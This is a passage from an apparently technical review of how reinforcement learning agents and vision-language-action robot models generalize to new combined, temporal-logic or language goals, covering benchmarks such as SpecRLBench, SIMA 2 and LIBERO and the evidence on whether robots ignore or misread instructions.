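If every action has a predictable result, an agent that wants the cup or the book can choose one and fetch it. If results are uncertain, this may be the wrong approach, as Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove with an example that works like a vending machine.

Suppose the machine has 15 buttons, one for each non-empty set of the four objects. Pressing a button releases a random member of its set. The press costs 0.5 divided by the square of the number of objects in the set, so more selective buttons cost more. A wanted object is worth 1. If the request is "the cup or the book", the expected returns include:

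- {cup}: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5
- {cup, book}: 1 − 0.125 = 0.875
- {cup, book, key}: 0.667 − 0.056 = 0.611

The best button is the one that matches the request, as it is for all 15 requests, but the agent cannot identify it from separate values for each object. The entry for the cup penalizes every other result, including the book, so it is highest for the {cup} button. For the same reason, the entry for the book is highest for the {book} button. Neither entry rewards an action for being certain to produce one or the other.

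With n goals, such a machine has 2ⁿ − 1 different best actions, one for each request, which comes to 65,535 for 16 goals. Optimal composition may therefore require exponentially many policies in the worst case.

Combined policies work much better in most environments than on this machine. Nangue Tasse and colleagues reported that breaking their assumptions had "minimal impact", and that the combined policies stayed optimal or nearly so even with random transitions. The 2026 experiments support this for mild randomness. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof made an agent in the grid slip in a wrong direction with probability between 0 and 0.5, and retrained it at each level. Both methods stayed close to the best achievable return when slips were rare and fell below it as slips became common. The base-task method declined faster, possibly because it combines several imperfect functions and their errors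 build up.

### The logic is outside the network

In all these agents, a rule written by people applies the logic, and the network supplies a store of values for single goals. The rule would work with a much cruder store. Suppose we give the route-storer, which keeps 16 fixed routes, the length of each route. When asked for "the cup or the key", it picks the shorter of two routes. When asked for "neither the cup nor the book", it rules out two routes and picks the shorter of the rest. It could carry out all 15 combinations in all four buildings, although it would still walk into a locked door because its routes are fixed.

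Success on combined goals is therefore poor evidence against stored routes. It shows that the agent has a value for each single goal and that something applies the logic correctly. In the Boolean task algebra, the designers wrote the part that applies the logic.

The agent as a whole is separable in mechanism because the same procedure reads any set of wanted outcomes. But the procedure looks up how hard a trip is, so a closed door causes the same problem as it does for a UVFA, and here the problem affects both learned functions.

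### Goals that unfold over time

Sets of outcomes cannot express an order of events, such as "bring the cup, then the book, and stay out of the kitchen until you have the cup". Linear temporal logic (LTL) can, because it adds "eventually", "always" and "until" to "and", "or" and "not". The smallest parts of a formula are *atomic propositions*, such as "in the kitchen". Designers usually supply a labelling function that specifies which propositions are true in each state. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) addresses the harder case where the agent must learn what the symbols refer to.

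A standard program can translate a formula into an *automaton*, a small machine whose states record progress. For the errand above, the states are, in order, cup still needed, book still needed, and finished. If the agent enters the kitchen too early, the automaton moves to a failure state. The translation is exact and involves no learning, so the methods differ mainly in how much of the formula they leave to the network.

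Skill Machines, which Nangue Tasse and colleagues introduced in 2024, leave very little to learning. As Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof describe the method, each state of the machine runs a skill composed with Boolean rules, and the machine changes state when the required propositions become true. The agent learns only extended value functions for single outcomes, as before. The test tasks included delivering coffee to an office without breaking any decorations and visiting four rooms in order.

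LTL2Action, from Pashootan Vaezipoor and colleagues in 2021, gives its network the whole formula. A graph neural network, which processes items and the links between them, encodes the formula's syntax tree. As the agent satisfies parts of the formula, a program reduces it to what remains. DeepLTL, from Mathias Jackermeier and Alessandro Abate in 2025, gives its network a sequence of subgoals, each with something to reach and things to avoid.

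Some networks must also learn what "not" means. In *Systematic Generalisation through Task Temporal Logic and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), León and colleagues trained such agents in a Minecraft environment, where the instruction was part of the network's input image. The symbol for wood meant "get wood", and adding a negation sign changed this to "get an object different from wood". When the sign came after the object's symbol, the network learned both kinds of instruction together. If the sign came before the symbol, the network learned mainly the positive instructions at first, and training could stall.

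León and colleagues do not think this had to do with language, since the network processed the whole instruction at once. They suspect that a sign in second place forced the network to use both positions to tell the two kinds of instruction apart. The algebra's rule for "not" is the same wherever the sign stands, whereas this network's progress depended on the notation. (Agents that receive negated instructions in ordinary language also have to learn what the negation does.)

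Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, move nearly all the logic out of the network. Their method, GenZ-LTL, handles a new formula in four steps:

1. Translate the formula into an automaton.
2. From the automaton's current state, list the subgoals that would make progress, each with the things the agent must avoid on the way.
3. Use learned values to choose the subgoal with the best balance of progress and safety.
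4. Let the network pursue that subgoal until the automaton changes state, then repeat. If the subgoal takes too long, switch to an alternative.

GenZ-LTL trains its network on one subgoal at a time, never on a whole formula. Where the sensors allow it, it also labels readings by their role in the current subgoal instead of by name. Suppose a robot has separate distance sensors for blue, green and yellow zones, and must reach blue while avoiding the other two. Before the network receives the readings, a program outside it labels the blue ones "reach" and merges the others into "avoid". The network never has to learn the difference between blue and green. When the goal changes from blue to green, the program changes the labels, and the network does the same task as before.

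### Success on unseen formulas

*SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) compared five of these methods. In a letter grid, the agent must reach some of 12 letters and avoid others. In a second environment, a robot does the same with coloured zones, and in a third, a robot arm does it with coloured regions in space. The layout of the letters and zones changes with every attempt. The table gives success rates first on formulas of the kind used in training, then on unseen formulas.

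| Method | What guides the policy | Letters | Zones | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | The whole remaining formula | 0.59 → 0.01 | 0.58 → 0.04 | 0.37 → 0.00 |
| RAD-embeddings | An encoding of the automaton | 0.91 → 0.79 | 0.92 → 0.69 | 0.96 → 0.75 |
| DeepLTL | An encoding of a subgoal sequence | 0.83 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.71 | 0.98 → 0.95 |
| GCRL-LTL | Subgoals from a heuristic search | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.85 → 0.63 | 0.90 → 0.82 |
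| GenZ-LTL | The current subgoal only | 0.98 → 0.94 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

Guo and colleagues attribute the declines to formulas whose automata or subgoal sequences go beyond those in training, but part of each decline may come from length. The unseen formulas contain about five targets, and the familiar ones two or three. An agent that remained equally reliable on each target would have about twice as many chances to fail, so its success rate would be roughly squared. For DeepLTL in the letter grid, squaring its success rate of 0.83 on familiar formulas gives 0.69, close to the 0.70 it scored on unseen ones, so the new structure may have had little effect. The same estimate is 0.35 for LTL2Action, which scored 0.01, and about 0.85 for RAD-embeddings in the zones, which scored 0.69. This suggests that new structure did hurt these two methods, which give their networks an encoding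 of the whole remaining task.

GenZ-LTL's network avoids this difficulty because it never receives a new formula. The automaton breaks the formula into subgoals like those the network was trained on, and the network only has to carry out each one reliably. Its high score is good evidence that the whole system can take new goals, but little evidence about whether the network could interpret a new formula. LTL2Action's network does have to interpret new formulas, so success there would have been stronger evidence, but it almost never succeeded.

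Another reason for GenZ-LTL's lead is that it trains its policy to treat everything on the "avoid" list as a hard constraint, which the other four methods do not. This matters most on tasks that never end. When agents in the letter grid had to keep visiting five letters while avoiding six others, DeepLTL broke the rule in 37% of runs, GCRL-LTL in 56% and GenZ-LTL in 3%. The same four researchers wrote both the benchmark and GenZ-LTL, so an independent comparison would be useful.

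### What the network loses by seeing one subgoal at a time

Breaking a goal into pieces can remove information that the agent needs for its first move. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) demonstrates this with two tasks in which the agent must fetch a parcel and then either a hammer or a wrench. The agent has to choose a room for the parcel, and one-way conveyor belts make the choice final. An agent that works on one subgoal at a time receives only "parcel" in both tasks, so it can't tell which room it will need and can succeed at most half the time. An agent given an encoding of the whole automaton quickly learned to choose correctly.

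*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) raises the same objection to methods that attend to a single subgoal. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that GenZ-LTL's greedy choices can miss a solution that exists. Giving the network less of the goal makes it easier to retask but prevents it from taking later parts into account.

A planner outside the network can restore some of that foresight. *SpecMAGIC* (2026), a method for teams of agents, searches over sequences of subtasks and gives each agent's policy a subtask to pursue. The planner guarantees that its plans satisfy the formula and that, given enough time, it will almost certainly find a plan if one exists. Unlike the delivery planner, it doesn't search over a map, and it leaves movement to learned policies.

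All the formulas in *SpecRLBench* use letters and colours that the agents encountered in training. Guo and colleagues list adaptation to new atomic propositions among the underexplored problems. The Boolean algebra has the same limit. An agent with values for four objects can pursue any set of them, but it has no values for a fifth.

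## Do agents in simulated worlds carry out new instructions?

In most of the systems that follow logical formulas, a program outside the network does much of the interpreting. An agent that follows instructions in words usually has no such program, so the network receives the words along with the camera image and has to learn what each word refers to and how the words combine.

Researchers test whether an agent has learned this by leaving some combinations out of training. Suppose the delivery agent has practised finding all four objects but has only ever picked up the key, the lamp and the cup. "Pick up the book" is then a new instruction made of familiar words, and an agent that obeys it shows compositional generalization. Memorized routes help little in these tests because the objects change places between attempts. In gSCAN, a benchmark set in a grid, the same phrase can require different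 actions. "The red small circle" refers to different circles in different scenes, and an agent told to move cautiously must look left and right before it crosses a grid line.

### Familiar words in new pairs

Oh, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Task Generalization with Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a world in the video game Minecraft with seven kinds of object, such as pigs, sheep and boxes, and three verbs: visit, pick up and transform. Their network received the verb and the object as two separate codes and practised only some of the pairs. It then succeeded in 99.8% of attempts on those pairs but in only 34.8% on the others. (An attempt counted only if the agent also judged correctly throughout whether it had finished.)

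An extra training objective based on analogies closed this gap. The network converts each task into a vector, and the objective pushes the step from "visit the pig" to "pick up the pig" to match the step from "visit the sheep" to "pick up the sheep". If "visit the pig" is at (1, 0), "pick up the pig" at (1, 1) and "visit the sheep" at (3, 0), then "pick up the sheep" should be at (3, 1), even if the agent has never practised it. Other terms in the objective stop different tasks from sharing a vector. Success on the unseen pairs rose to 99.5%.

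Much of this success is due to the designers, who in effect built into the training the assumption that verbs and objects vary independently. Their influence is clearer in a variant with a fourth verb, "interact with", which meant picking up some kinds of object and transforming others. An agent that has never practised with a kind of object can't tell which action applies to it. Success rose from 2.2% to 99.7% because Oh and colleagues drew analogies only between objects in the same group, which gave the network the missing information.

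Another network carried out lists of instructions. It completed 95% of the four-item lists in training. If its error rate per instruction stayed the same, it would complete about 77% of 20-item lists (0.95⁵), and it completed 75%. With unseen instructions, it completed 56% of the 20-item lists. The longer lists therefore caused few errors beyond those expected from their length, but the new instructions caused additional errors.

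*Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (Hermann, Hill et al., 2017) tested pairs of colours and shapes instead of verbs and objects. The agent stood in a room with two objects and had to pick the one that matched a phrase such as "blue ladder". It trained on about 90% of the possible pairs and could also interpret the remaining 10%. Both objects in each test room matched held-out phrases, so the agent could not find the right one by ruling out a familiar one. It succeeded even when it had never been trained on colour or shape words alone.

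Results for comparative words were mixed. After learning "larger" and "smaller" on ten shapes, the agent applied the words to new shapes almost perfectly. It applied "lighter" and "darker" to new colours better than chance but made mistakes. Hermann and colleagues suggest that a few colours are not enough examples for the agent to learn how the red, green and blue values in an image relate to the shades people see.

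The agent's training gives some evidence of how it stores its knowledge. When the agent learned from rewards alone, it made no progress even after millions of attempts. It learned fastest with additional prediction tasks, including predicting the next camera image from the current image and the agent's action. The instruction is not an input to that prediction, so the network acquired a small, one-step world model that does not depend on the goal. The prediction task helped because the policy shared some of the layers it trained, but the agent didn't use the predictions to plan.

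### One network with different kinds of experience

Oh and colleagues improved generalization by changing the training objective. In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) instead used a fairly standard network, with no special objective for combining words, and changed what the agent experienced.

In a simulated 3D room, an agent learned to find about 40 objects and to lift about 30 of them. When told to lift the other 12, it did so with near-perfect accuracy. In another experiment, the agent learned to lift a set of objects and to put some of them on a bed or a tray. When then told to place ten objects that it had only ever lifted, it put them in the right place more than 90% of the time.

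A single lifting routine could explain the first result. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that lifting in this room takes the same movements whatever the object's shape. The agent could walk to the named object, as it had practised, and run the routine. Its mechanism would still be partly separable, because the object's name would guide its search in the same way for both verbs, but it would not need to predict what happens when it lifts a helicopter. Putting is a somewhat better test, since an object's shape affects how the agent can carry it past the head of the bed and set it down.

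Negated instructions were much harder for this network, which had to learn "not" from examples. Each room held two objects. The agent learned to find the box when asked for "a box" and the other object when asked for "not a box". The researchers then negated eight words that the agent had seen only in positive instructions. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

| Words negated in training | Accuracy on those words | Accuracy on held-out words |
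|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

When trained with six words, the agent did worse than chance, and if asked for something other than a teddy, it was more likely to go to the teddy. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not a box" as a list of the other training objects. Such lists work for the six training words but not for a new one. With 100 words, separate lists may be harder to learn than a general rule, which could explain the improvement.

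All three rows used the same network design. The 100-word agent's results suggest that this kind of network can largely treat "not" separately from the word that follows it, given enough examples. Someone who tested only the six-word agent might conclude that it can't. The 100-word agent still went to the forbidden object, or otherwise failed, on 22% of the held-out instructions.

The agent's view of the world also affected how well it carried out new instructions. Hill and colleagues compared a 3D room with a grid that the agent saw from above. In both, the agent practised putting three objects on a bed and was then tested on seven others. It scored 0.63 in the 3D room and 0.40 in the grid, averaged over five training runs each. When the grid scrolled to keep the agent at the centre of the image, the score rose to 0.60.

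A scrolling view also hides parts of the room, which might have forced the agent to remember more. To check this, the researchers enlarged the view to always show the whole room, and the agent still scored 0.64. They conclude that it helps to have the agent in the same place in every image. With a fixed camera, the agent can appear in any of 81 squares, and the network has to learn that carrying a teddy in one corner is the same activity as carrying it in another, which is mostly unnecessary with a centred view.

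The number of practice objects probably mattered for putting as well. The agent in the 3D room scored over 90% after practising with nearly 20 objects and 63% after practising with three, although those two experiments also differed in other ways. In a separate test of new colour-shape pairs, an agent that could walk around and look at the objects scored 1.00, while a nearly identical network that learned from single still images scored 0.80.

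These comparisons make it harder to infer an agent's internal structure from its design. The same network can generalize a word well or badly depending on its training, so a successful test is evidence of separable goals only for agents with that training and for that kind of instruction. Hill and colleagues stress that their agent is far from fully systematic, and that a critic can always describe its successes as filling in gaps between training examples.

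Language may not have been essential to this generalization. In one grid task, the agent received no instruction and had to learn from its first reward which kind of object to collect. Leaving out the attempts in which its first choice was wrong, it coped with new combinations of colour and shape about as well as an agent that was told the target. (An agent that infers its task in this way has no goal input for anyone to change.)

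### Commercial games and a control without language

A single room offers few opportunities to do the wrong thing. In 2021, researchers at DeepMind moved to a broad range of automatically generated tasks in a world called XLand. SIMA, a later DeepMind agent, plays video games made for people. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) describes how SIMA learned by imitating recordings of people playing, each paired with instructions. SIMA receives the image on the screen and an instruction such as "collect carbon", then operates a keyboard and mouse. Most of its tasks take less than about ten seconds.

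Recordings of players also contain their habits. If the screen shows a knife, a cutting board and a carrot, an agent can guess what to do without reading the instruction. Abi Raad and colleagues therefore chose situations that allowed several different tasks. In some tests, the agent failed at once if it touched a wrong object. In others, they gave a new instruction before the agent had finished the first, to see whether it would switch.

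They also trained a control agent that never received instructions, either in training or in testing. Its score shows how far habit alone can go. On a set of tasks in *No Man's Sky*, a game about exploring planets, the results were:

| Player | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Agent without language | 11% |
| SIMA | 34% |
| People experienced at the game | 60% |

An agent with no goal input could therefore achieve about a third of SIMA's success rate. The other 23 percentage points are good evidence that SIMA's behaviour depended on the instruction. SIMA also clearly outperformed the control in all seven environments where the researchers compared them.

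However, *No Man's Sky* was one of SIMA's training games. To test transfer, Abi Raad and colleagues trained further agents, each on all but one of the environments, and tested each agent in the one it had not seen. These agents almost always did better than the agent without language, and sometimes matched an agent trained only on the test environment. General skills, such as going down a hill or picking up an object of a given colour, transferred better than skills specific to one game. Many games use the left mouse button to take hold of things, which helped.

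The clearest case of transfer is *Goat Simulator 3*, in which the player controls a goat. The agent had never acted in the game, and its vision components had not trained on images from it, although they had trained on images from some of the other environments where the agent had never acted. The agent still did about as well as a specialist trained on the game, but the specialist was a fairly weak standard because the researchers had relatively little data from it.

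SIMA also needed help to give instructions enough weight. When it chooses an action, it scores the options twice, once with the instruction and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

final score = score with instruction + λ × (score with instruction − score without)

Suppose the instruction is to fetch a cup, and λ is 1. Walking straight ahead scores 1.5 with the instruction and 1.6 without it, while turning towards the cup scores 1.0 with it and 0.2 without. Without the adjustment, the agent walks ahead, because 1.5 is more than 1.0. With the adjustment, walking ahead scores 1.4 and turning scores 1.8, so the agent turns.

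In three research environments, SIMA did noticeably worse without this adjustment, but still much better than the agent without language. The goal input therefore affected the network's choices, but not always enough to override its habits. An agent's goal can be separable at the input for some instructions, while for others the agent acts from habit.

### Knowledge from outside the games

SIMA learned its vocabulary from the instructions in its recordings, so it could not interpret words that never occurred there. Its successor, described in *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), starts with a much larger vocabulary because it is built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a Google language model that also accepts images. DeepMind trained the agent further on gameplay, then with reinforcement learning on tasks in the training games.

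The team tested SIMA 2 in two games they had left out of training, the Viking survival game ASKA and Minecraft. Of the 50 kinds of task they used in Minecraft, the original SIMA could do only two, harvesting dirt and fighting spiders, while SIMA 2 completed tasks of 26 kinds. In ASKA, the original could do little beyond opening the map or picking up something next to it, whereas SIMA 2 could find a campfire and use unfamiliar menus.

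People also find these games hard at first. The team recruited players who had experience with video games but not with these two. On their first attempts, the players succeeded on about 19% of a selection of Minecraft tasks and 32% of a selection of ASKA tasks. The team suggests that SIMA 2's ability in a new game is approaching a beginner's, but warns against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison. People more often ran out of time, while the agent more often failed to explore well.

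Neither general knowledge nor training in games seems to be enough alone. Without gameplay training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded on only 3.2% of tasks in the training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%, even after considerable work on their prompts. The original SIMA was trained on many games but lacked Gemini's knowledge, and it transferred poorly to Minecraft. SIMA 2 appears to combine Gemini's existing knowledge of zombies and campfires with movements learned from other games.

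This makes it harder to define what counts as new. SIMA 2 had never acted in Minecraft, but Minecraft is common in the kind of material used to train language models, and its developers chose the game partly to see whether the agent could use that knowledge. ASKA is a stricter test because it came out only in June 2024. Tasks in either game can also resemble those in the training games, many of which involve gathering materials, building and fighting.

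Some of SIMA 2's more striking abilities involve understanding new descriptions instead of pursuing new goals. It follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all its gameplay instructions were in English. It also chops down a tree when given an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji. Like a request for the "mug" instead of the "cup", these instructions mainly test the agent's vocabulary.

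SIMA 2 sometimes writes out its interpretation of an instruction before acting. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it wrote that the target was the red house down the street, and went there. The written target looks like a goal variable, since the agent receives its own text as an input to later actions. Researchers could test this by changing "red" to "blue" in that text and checking whether the agent goes to a different house.

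The comparisons with the original SIMA, Gemini and people show that SIMA 2 is a more capable player in unfamiliar games. They do not measure how often SIMA 2 would succeed in those games without an instruction, which the earlier control measured for SIMA. An agent that gathers wood whenever it sees a tree will complete some wood-gathering tasks regardless of its instructions. A no-instruction control would be especially useful for SIMA 2 because it is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a network that turns images and instructions into actions, and robots that run on VLA models often ignore new instructions.

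## Why do robot models often disregard new instructions?

As a control, researchers gave several vision-language-action (VLA) models that operate robot arms a blank instruction and counted how often the robot still did its task. In many scenes it often succeeded, largely because of how developers train these models.

### From images and words to movements

Developers usually make a VLA model by taking a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, and training it further to output robot movements. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two common designs. OpenVLA divides each dimension of a movement into 256 steps and gives each step a token in the language model's vocabulary, so it produces a movement the same way it would produce a sentence. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, adds a smaller network called an action expert. The vision-language model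 processes the camera images and the instruction, and the action expert uses the resulting features to turn random noise into a short sequence of movements. Its successor, π0.5, also has an action expert.

Developers first train the model on recordings of many robots doing many tasks (more than 970,000 recordings for OpenVLA), then fine-tune it on a small set of demonstrations of the tasks they want. In both stages the model learns by imitation, using the images and the instruction to predict what the demonstrator did.

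Most tests of instruction following use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which an arm moves household objects. It has four suites of ten tasks, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from slight shifts in where the objects start. Many models score above 90% on these tasks.

Demonstrations for fine-tuning often come from an operator who repeats one task in one scene. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, use an inequality from information theory to explain why this is a problem:

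I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side measures how much the instruction ℓ and the action a reveal about each other when the scene v is already known. The right side measures how uncertain the instruction is given the scene. Suppose the delivery agent's demonstrations always show the key errand in the first building, the lamp errand in the second, and so on. The building then identifies the errand, so the right side is zero and the instruction cannot help predict the action. If all four errands were equally common in every building, the right side would be 2 bits, and an agent that disregarded the instruction would fetch the right object only a quarter of the time.

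The inequality describes only the data, so it doesn't determine what the network will learn from them. An agent could imitate the one-errand demonstrations perfectly by recognizing the building and repeating the errand demonstrated there, by treating each instruction as the label of a stored route, or by finding the named object and working out how to reach it. All three policies fit the demonstrations, so training may produce any of them or a mixture.

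### Success without an instruction

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested three fine-tuned models on LIBERO, first with normal instructions and then with none. The table gives the success rates in percent for both conditions.

| Model | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6 → 83.2 | 98.4 → 98.2 | 94.5 → 85.0 | 97.9 → 10.0 |
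| π0.5 | 98.8 → 68.2 | 98.2 → 56.6 | 92.4 → 71.6 | 98.0 → 10.2 |
| π0 | 96.8 → 28.0 | 98.8 → 26.8 | 85.2 → 15.6 | 95.8 → 3.4 |

OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA that predicts continuous movements, did almost as well without instructions in three of the four suites. π0.5 still succeeded in 51.7% of attempts without them, averaged over all four. In the Goal suite, however, all ten tasks take place in the same scene, so only the instruction distinguishes them. Without it, no model succeeded in more than about 10% of attempts, which is what a robot would score if it always performed the same one of the ten tasks.

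π0 lost far more than the others, which suggests that it depended more on the instruction. However, a blank instruction is also an unusual input, and it may have disrupted π0's movements. Lian and colleagues avoided this problem by training a model without instructions from the start. Their model scored 90.2% on Spatial, 99.6% on Object and 86.0% on Long, close to a model trained with instructions, but only 9.8% on Goal, compared with 97.4%. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, another simulated benchmark, the model trained without language succeeded in 44.6% of attempts and the ordinary model in 47.8%.

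These comparisons show that a robot can do well on much of LIBERO and RoboCasa without language, but not that a model trained with instructions disregards them, because the model trained without them is a different network. Lian and colleagues also looked for the shortcut in two collections of real robot recordings that were more varied. The final prediction error was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. They call these values comparable, but the error was more than 60% higher without instructions, so the instructions clearly helped. In simulated scenes that looked unlike the recordings, the model without instructions almost never succeeded, while an ordinary model of the same kind succeeded 55.2% of the time.

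### New instructions in familiar scenes

Leaving the instruction blank shows what a robot does by default, but not whether it would obey a different request. Fei and colleagues began with a weaker change and reworded the instructions. For example, "push the plate to the front of the stove" became a request to propel the flat surface used for holding food towards the area for cooking. Averaged over ten models, success fell by 25.3 percentage points, the second-smallest drop among seven kinds of change. (Moving the camera or changing the arm's starting pose did more damage.)

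A robot can pass this test by understanding the new wording or by ignoring all wording, since the task stays the same. Fei and colleagues therefore ran two more tests. When they left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object suite. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero. In nearly all the runs they examined, the robot carried on with the original task. They conclude that the models tend to ignore language completely.

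OpenVLA and π0 do not ignore language completely, since rewording the instructions alone cut OpenVLA's success from 76.5% to 26.8% and π0's from 94.2% to 61.0%. OpenVLA-OFT comes closer to ignoring it, but even OpenVLA-OFT needs the instruction in the Goal suite. Fei and colleagues report that removing the instruction seriously hurt its performance only in the Long suite, while Fang and colleagues found this in the Goal suite. The Goal result is easier to explain, because ten tasks share a scene there, and the model that Lian and colleagues trained without language had the same weakness.

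When Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction with a string of random letters, the robot still picked up the salad dressing. When they removed the salad dressing, it reached for the empty spot. It could put a bowl on the stove and turn on the stove separately, but it failed when one instruction combined the two tasks. Its success rate also fell sharply when they changed the task or moved the objects far enough.

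*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in the benchmark's released code that makes part of this evidence unreliable. In tests with a changed task, the code gave the robot the old instruction but scored it on the new task, so a perfectly obedient robot would have failed. The benchmark's maintainers have acknowledged the fault. It does not affect the tests that only moved objects, but it might affect the random-letter test if the letters reached the robot through the same code.

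After Chen and colleagues corrected the fault, π0.5 still scored only 53.0% on changed tasks in the Spatial suite and between 11.0% and 21.2% in the other three, compared with more than 91% on the original tasks. The changed tasks were feasible. In the Object suite, where π0.5 scored 11.0%, a hand-written program with access to the exact positions of the objects succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts.

*LIBERO-CF*, a benchmark by Fang and colleagues, measures what the robot does when it fails. Each of its 50 counterfactual instructions specifies a different but feasible task in a LIBERO scene. Some involve an object that was only part of the background in training, and others involve one that was absent from fine-tuning. The researchers recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object, whether the robot completed the requested task, and whether it completed the old one.

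| Model | Touched the requested object | Completed the requested task | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |

An object left over from the old task drew the robot away from new tasks that it could sometimes do. When Fang and colleagues removed this object in the Spatial part of the benchmark, π0.5's success on the same new instructions rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. The model still failed nearly half the time, so some of its failures must have other causes.

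The new instruction did influence the robot's choice, but often not enough to change it. Fang and colleagues plotted where π0.5 closed its gripper across 50 attempts. It grasped mainly at the old object when the instruction was blank, but its grasps were spread over both the old object and the requested one when it was given a new instruction.

### Does the robot ignore the words or look them up?

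Fang and colleagues attribute the failures to a visual shortcut, in which the scene suggests a familiar task and the instruction is too weak to override it. Chen and colleagues propose that the instruction does select the robot's behaviour, but only from a stock of familiar movements, so a new instruction produces the movement that goes with the most similar old one. For example, when they asked π0.5 to put a plate on the cabinet, it neatly put the bowl there instead, as in its demonstrations. On this account, the robot resembles the route-storer from the delivery example, except that it uses the nearest entry when its list has no exact match.

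To test this, they made 381 small changes to LIBERO instructions or scenes, and a person labelled what π0.5 did in each video.

| Behaviour | Runs |
|---|---|
| Repeated the original task | 200 |
| Performed another task from training | 59 |
| Combined parts of familiar tasks | 5 |
| Did what the change required, or nearly | 101 |
| Made no coherent movement | 16 |

The robot showed familiar behaviour in 264 of 381 runs (69%). In some of these runs, that behaviour was still a valid response, for instance when the target had moved by only 10 cm. Excluding the two kinds of change where this was possible raises the share to 87% of 291 runs. A second person independently labelled 117 of the videos and agreed with the first in 91% of cases on whether the behaviour was familiar. GR00T-N1.7, an Nvidia robot model with a different design, showed familiar behaviour in 73% of the same tests.

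Many of these runs fit both explanations. In the Long suite, for example, the robot repeated the original task in 56 of 72 runs, as it would have if it had disregarded its instruction. The Goal suite is more informative because all ten tasks share the same scene. When the researchers changed several parts of an instruction at once, π0.5 performed a different familiar task in 21 of 30 runs. The scene had not changed, so the new words must have caused the switch. Across all the changes in the Goal suite, π0.5 repeated the original task in 55 of 120 runs. Even these repeats suggest that it used the words, because the scene could not have shown which of the ten tasks the altered instruction came from.

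The robot also used its camera to adjust its movements. In one test, Chen and colleagues kept the instruction the same but swapped the named object with another, and π0.5 usually reached for whatever was now in the familiar place. In nine runs, they shifted that wrong object by 10 cm, and the robot followed it to its new position every time. It had chosen the wrong target, but it was not replaying movements to fixed coordinates. This resembles goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new setting.

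Evidence from inside the models also suggests that the wording of an instruction affects what the robot does. Chen and colleagues took 45 Goal runs in which π0.5 had performed the wrong familiar task. For each run, they compared the features that the model's action expert reads with the features for each of the ten training instructions, using the same image. In 34 of the 45 runs, the closest match was the instruction for the task that the robot went on to perform. Comparing the wording alone identified that task in 22 runs, so the features contained information about which task the robot would perform beyond the similarity of the words.

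They then changed these features while the robot was moving, using 50 pairs of tasks from the Object suite and running each pair four times. Whenever the action expert needed features, they gave it those computed from the other task's instruction and opening image. The arm ended up closer to the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of 200 control runs. The robot completed the original task in all 200 control runs but in none of the runs with changed features, and it never completed the other task. The same experiment on GR00T-N1.7 redirected the robot in 121 of 200 runs, but it again never completed the other task.

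The experiment shows that these features affect where the arm goes, but it does not isolate a goal variable. The replacement included an image of the other scene as well as the other instruction, and that image never updated after the opening moment. The model was therefore controlling the arm from an outdated view of the wrong scene, which may be why the arm never finished the task. The effect also varied across the 50 pairs, with all four of π0.5's runs ending nearer the new object in 25 pairs and none doing so in 21.

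Chen and colleagues ran a more selective test on recorded images from a real robot arm. When they replaced only the part of the model's features that came from the instruction, the predicted movement changed to the new target in about three quarters of 48 pairs. When they replaced only the part that came from the image, it did so in about a fifth of pairs. This test comes closer to changing the goal alone, but the model only predicted movements and did not carry them out. The test also does not show whether the instruction signal selects among stored movements or guides a process shared across goals.

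Tests with reworded instructions provide separate evidence that models process the words without using them well. In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yin and Zhang (2026) studied VLA-Adapter, a small model that succeeded in 98.2% of Goal tasks with the original wording but only 46.8% with new wording. When they ran it on reworded instructions but replaced the language features just before the last block of its action network with those from the original wording, success rose from 60% to 96%.

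Replacing the features restored the exact input the action network was trained on, so this result alone does not show that the model interpreted the reworded instruction correctly. Yin and Zhang therefore also compared the movement produced by each reworded instruction with the movements produced by all ten original instructions. The closest match was the correct task in 67.5% of cases for VLA-Adapter and 94.1% for π0.5, compared with 10% by chance. The models had usually identified the task, but the action network was too sensitive to the exact form of the features.

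The evidence supports both explanations, each for a different kind of training data. When each scene had only one task, as in most of LIBERO, the picture alone can trigger the old behaviour. When several tasks shared a scene, the model had to use the instruction, but could treat it as a label for a stored movement. π0.5 shows both problems, depending on the suite.

### Amplifying the instruction

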